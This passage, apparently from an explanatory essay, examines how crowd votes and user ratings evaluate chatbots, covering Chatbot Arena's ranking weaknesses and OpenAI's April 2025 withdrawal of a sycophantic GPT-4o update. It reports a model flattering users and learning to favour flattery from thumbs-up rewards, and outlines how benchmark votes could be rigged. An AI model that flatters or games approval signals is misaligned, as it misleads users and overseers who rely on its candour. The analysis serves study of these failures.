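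Developers can also learn from the conversations that the site shares with them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. In their experiment, training a model with 70% Arena data rather than none raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from the site's prompts, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in human votes. The experiment still suggests that a developer can improve a model on this kind of prompt without improving it much elsewhere.

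Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score permanently and limiting the number of versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. They also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site listed only 47 as retired. LMArena disputes the accusation of favouritism. It says its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

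The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September 2025 adopts part of this. LMArena promises a public list of retired models, and it now labels scores from private testing "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release. But developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. The software developer Willison had complained that this hides useful information about how consistently a company builds good models. Without a record of the other attempts, readers also can't judge how much luck contributed to a published score.

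### Two votes that changed the leader

When the top models are nearly tied, very few votes can decide which one ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of one Arena dataset, moved GPT-4-0125-preview ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. One prompt asked how to package Python code so others could install it, and the other asked for C++ projects a student could put on a CV.

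Surprising losses have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry fit adjusts a model's score according to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss counts 0.95 against its score, while a win counts only 0.05 in its favor. For a model with 3,000 votes, removing one such loss raises the score by about 0.2 points, nearly twice as much as removing a loss in an even contest.

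A change of 0.2 points matters only if two models are practically tied, as these two were. In November 2026 they were still adjacent, in 283rd and 284th place. A developer choosing between them would have lost little by picking the worse one. But journalists and investors may wrongly treat first place as meaningful when the evidence can't show which of the top two models is better.

### Votes cast in bad faith

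Someone with a stake in a model could also rig votes in its favour. *Arena (AI platform)*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a Fast Company article about a study finding that hundreds of rigged votes can skew the rankings. This is plausible, since a new model may have only a few thousand votes and be only a few points from its neighbours. To rig votes, a person has to recognise the favoured model despite the anonymous labels, so much of the defence is keeping models anonymous. The site discards conversations that reveal a model's identity, and since January 2026 it has applied such filters more consistently.

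A second defence is to detect unusual voters. Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They ran the check at five random points in a person's voting history, so that nobody could time their behaviour to avoid it. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 suspicious ones, who had done things like typing "hi" a hundred times. The stricter version of the check flagged 14 people, 13 of them suspicious, but missed the other 12 suspicious users. The site has removed votes from statistically anomalous users since September 2025.

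The test is better at detecting people who vote at random than a partisan who votes sensibly on most pairs. It could also remove a pharmacist whose votes differ from the crowd's because she keeps rejecting popular answers that give wrong doses. LMArena's requirement for fresh votes after a release also helps, because it reduces the influence of any small group of votes.

### A panel that selects itself

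Unlike voters in an election, Chatbot Arena's voters select themselves and can vote as often as they like. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The site has grown much larger since then, but a person who votes every day still has more influence than one who visits once.

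The volunteers also write the questions, so unlike voters in an election, they don't all face the same ballot. A group of enthusiastic programmers therefore affects the ranking through both its prompts and its preferences. A company that needs a chatbot to answer parents' medical questions would learn more from pharmacists judging answers to such questions than from millions of votes on whatever visitors happened to ask.

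Volunteers are unpaid, so they have no quota to rush through, and many presumably want to know which answer is better. But the site can't easily check whether they vote carefully, because they bring their own prompts and it doesn't know the correct answers. It also can't withhold pay from careless voters. Each prompt normally gets one vote, so when a pharmacist votes against an answer that gives a wrong dose, the vote affects only the two models' scores. A parent who later asks the same question may vote for the wrong dose.

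## OpenAI's April 2025 choice between two versions of GPT-4o

A company's own users can help decide which version of a chatbot everyone gets. In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to replace the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT with an update. Users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

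Most of what outsiders know comes from two OpenAI accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the withdrawal, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

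### From candidate to withdrawal

Engineers built many candidate updates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual favourite HH and the late-March version it would replace GG. Before releasing HH, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about how it behaved.

- *Offline evaluations* ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy.
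- Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- An *A/B test* gave the update to a small number of users. OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

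OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

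The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team running the vibe check found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the release, it had identified the fault rather than just felt a vague unease.

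### Thumbs in the training data

OpenAI pooled judgements in two places, the first of which was training. It trains GPT-4o on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

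Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and a small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but two points lower on signals of user approval. If approval has 15% of the total weight, the candid reply leads by $0.85\times1-0.15\times2=0.55$ points. One change that raises the weight of approval to 25% reduces that lead to 0.25 points. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 35% and puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.05 points.

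Even a lead this small can change how a model behaves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses methods including *best-of-N* selection, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a model flatters in one reply out of five, and the reward always scores flattering replies slightly higher, the highest-scoring of eight replies will be flattering 83% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used, has a similar effect.

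Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a poor sample of users' judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore learned to score flattery highly. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Such a model would give a lower score to a chatbot that asks for a child's weight before giving a dose than to one that answers immediately.

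Meta used predicted thumbs only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward. It also had reason to be cautious, because users' engagement had fallen with one of its own releases even though a reward model gave that version a win rate of 70.7%. Meta could detect the problem because engagement was its goal. HH appears to have increased usage, so the same check would not have revealed a problem with it.

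It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had collected this data for years but apparently not used it in this way before. However, OpenAI's first account describes the feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps OpenAI used it less directly for earlier versions.

### Many users against a few testers

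OpenAI pooled evidence a second time when it made the release decision, weighing its testers' remarks against the users' figures. Users' thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and a measure in the A/B test, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on the test. The good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked, and it didn't settle whether the new behaviour was good for users.

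The large number of users also couldn't correct an error they shared, such as liking praise they hadn't earned. The daily return figures reflected more than single replies, but people come back to a chatbot that pleases them as well as to one that helps them.

The testers had information that thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts could not provide. They spent long periods with the model and knew OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Someone who sees a chatbot praise five weak ideas in a row learns something about its policy that no single reply would reveal. But the release process had no measure of sycophancy, so the decision-makers received this knowledge only as a subjective remark.

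Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and each of five testers independently reports that something is off with 50% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. If two of the five object, the probability that the update is sycophantic rises from 10% to 32%. Passing an A/B test doesn't change that probability if sycophantic and sound updates pass equally often. If 90% of sycophantic updates pass and only 60% of sound ones do, passing raises the probability to 42%. Either figure would probably justify a delay of a few days to investigate.

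Those numbers are invented because OpenAI has not disclosed the real ones. It has not said how many testers there were, how many objected, how many users were in the A/B test, how long the test ran or how large HH's lead was. The testers worked together, so two objections may have been weaker evidence than two independent ones. It is hard to say whether the decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it or only looks so in hindsight, without knowing how many false alarms testers had raised about earlier updates.

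The published evidence doesn't show how much worse HH was than GG, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI restored GG anyway, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The users who complained loudest about HH may also have differed from those in the A/B test. Or people may have compared their conversations in public after the full release and seen a pattern that none of them could see alone.

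### How a reply can win and a policy lose

Suppose users ask a chatbot about twenty plans, of which fifteen are sound and five have a serious flaw. A candid policy approves the sound plans in a plain tone and points out the flaws in the others. A flattering policy praises all twenty warmly. Users prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time on the sound plans, because it is warmer, and 40% of the time on the flawed ones, because some users see that the criticism is useful. Overall, the flattering reply wins 55% of comparisons.

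Suppose each warm reply gives the user one point, and carrying out a flawed plan takes away ten. The user of the candid policy drops three of the five flawed plans.

| | Flattering policy | Candid policy |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons won | 55% | 45% |
| Value of warm replies | 20 | 0 |
| Flawed plans carried out | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of those plans | −50 | −20 |
| Total for the month | −30 | −20 |

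The flattering policy wins 55% of the vote but leaves the user ten points worse off. The vote counts every reply equally, whether the plan is a dinner menu or a resignation letter, and users vote before a flawed plan does any harm. If a flawed plan set the user back by less than about 6.7 points, the flattering policy would be the better one, and its share of the vote would still be 55%.

The flattering policy also makes praise uninformative. Three quarters of the plans are sound, so a user whose plan it praises still knows only that the plan has a 75% chance of being sound, whereas praise from the candid policy means that the plan is sound. A rater who sees one warm reply to one good plan can't detect this loss, because either policy could have written the reply.

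Measuring a policy's habits therefore requires many replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where the readers had blamed the writer. Eleven AI models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The readers could be wrong about any one conflict, but a rate of 51% over 2,000 posts is hard to explain as a series of reasonable disagreements. A test like this would have quantified the testers' impression of HH.

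### Approval after several weeks

Research since the withdrawal supports the idea that people approve of sycophancy in the moment. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. When participants discussed a real conflict of their own, the sycophantic version also made them about 10% less willing to repair it. The study measured only stated willingness and didn't track what participants did afterward.

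*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the 55% in the example. In one study, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to continue with. Chance would give 33%. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

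A longer A/B test alone probably wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, because people continued to rate the sycophantic chatbot's conversations as more helpful than the neutral one's throughout the three weeks. The researchers found the drawback only because they asked participants about life outside the chat.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend, a trait that partly overlaps with sycophancy. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People nevertheless became more attached to the friendlier versions, and a month of use brought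 no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. Raters voting on the first day would have exaggerated the friendlier version's appeal, though they would still have chosen it after a month.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The paper acknowledges that some people may really want to hand decisions over, in which case their approval isn't a mistake.

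### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback, and to let more users test updates before release. In its second account, it went further and committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, for some updates, to offer an early trial to users who volunteer.

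OpenAI's promise to block launches changes the aggregation rule, since testers' objections can now act as a veto instead of one consideration among several. Like a unanimity rule for juries, a veto should stop more bad versions but also delay more sound ones. OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object.

The best-documented change was in the training of GPT-5, released in August 2025, when OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself. If it used similar graders in training and testing, these measurements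 share the weakness of the thumbs data, because the model was trained to score well on the kind of measure used to evaluate it.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company has changed how it uses user feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details. The company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced new test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

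Many users disliked GPT-5, which was less flattering than GPT-4o. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), people attached to GPT-4o complained that they had lost their rapport with the model, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had a sycophancy score as well as usage figures, but it hasn't explained how it would choose between a less sycophantic model and one that people used more.
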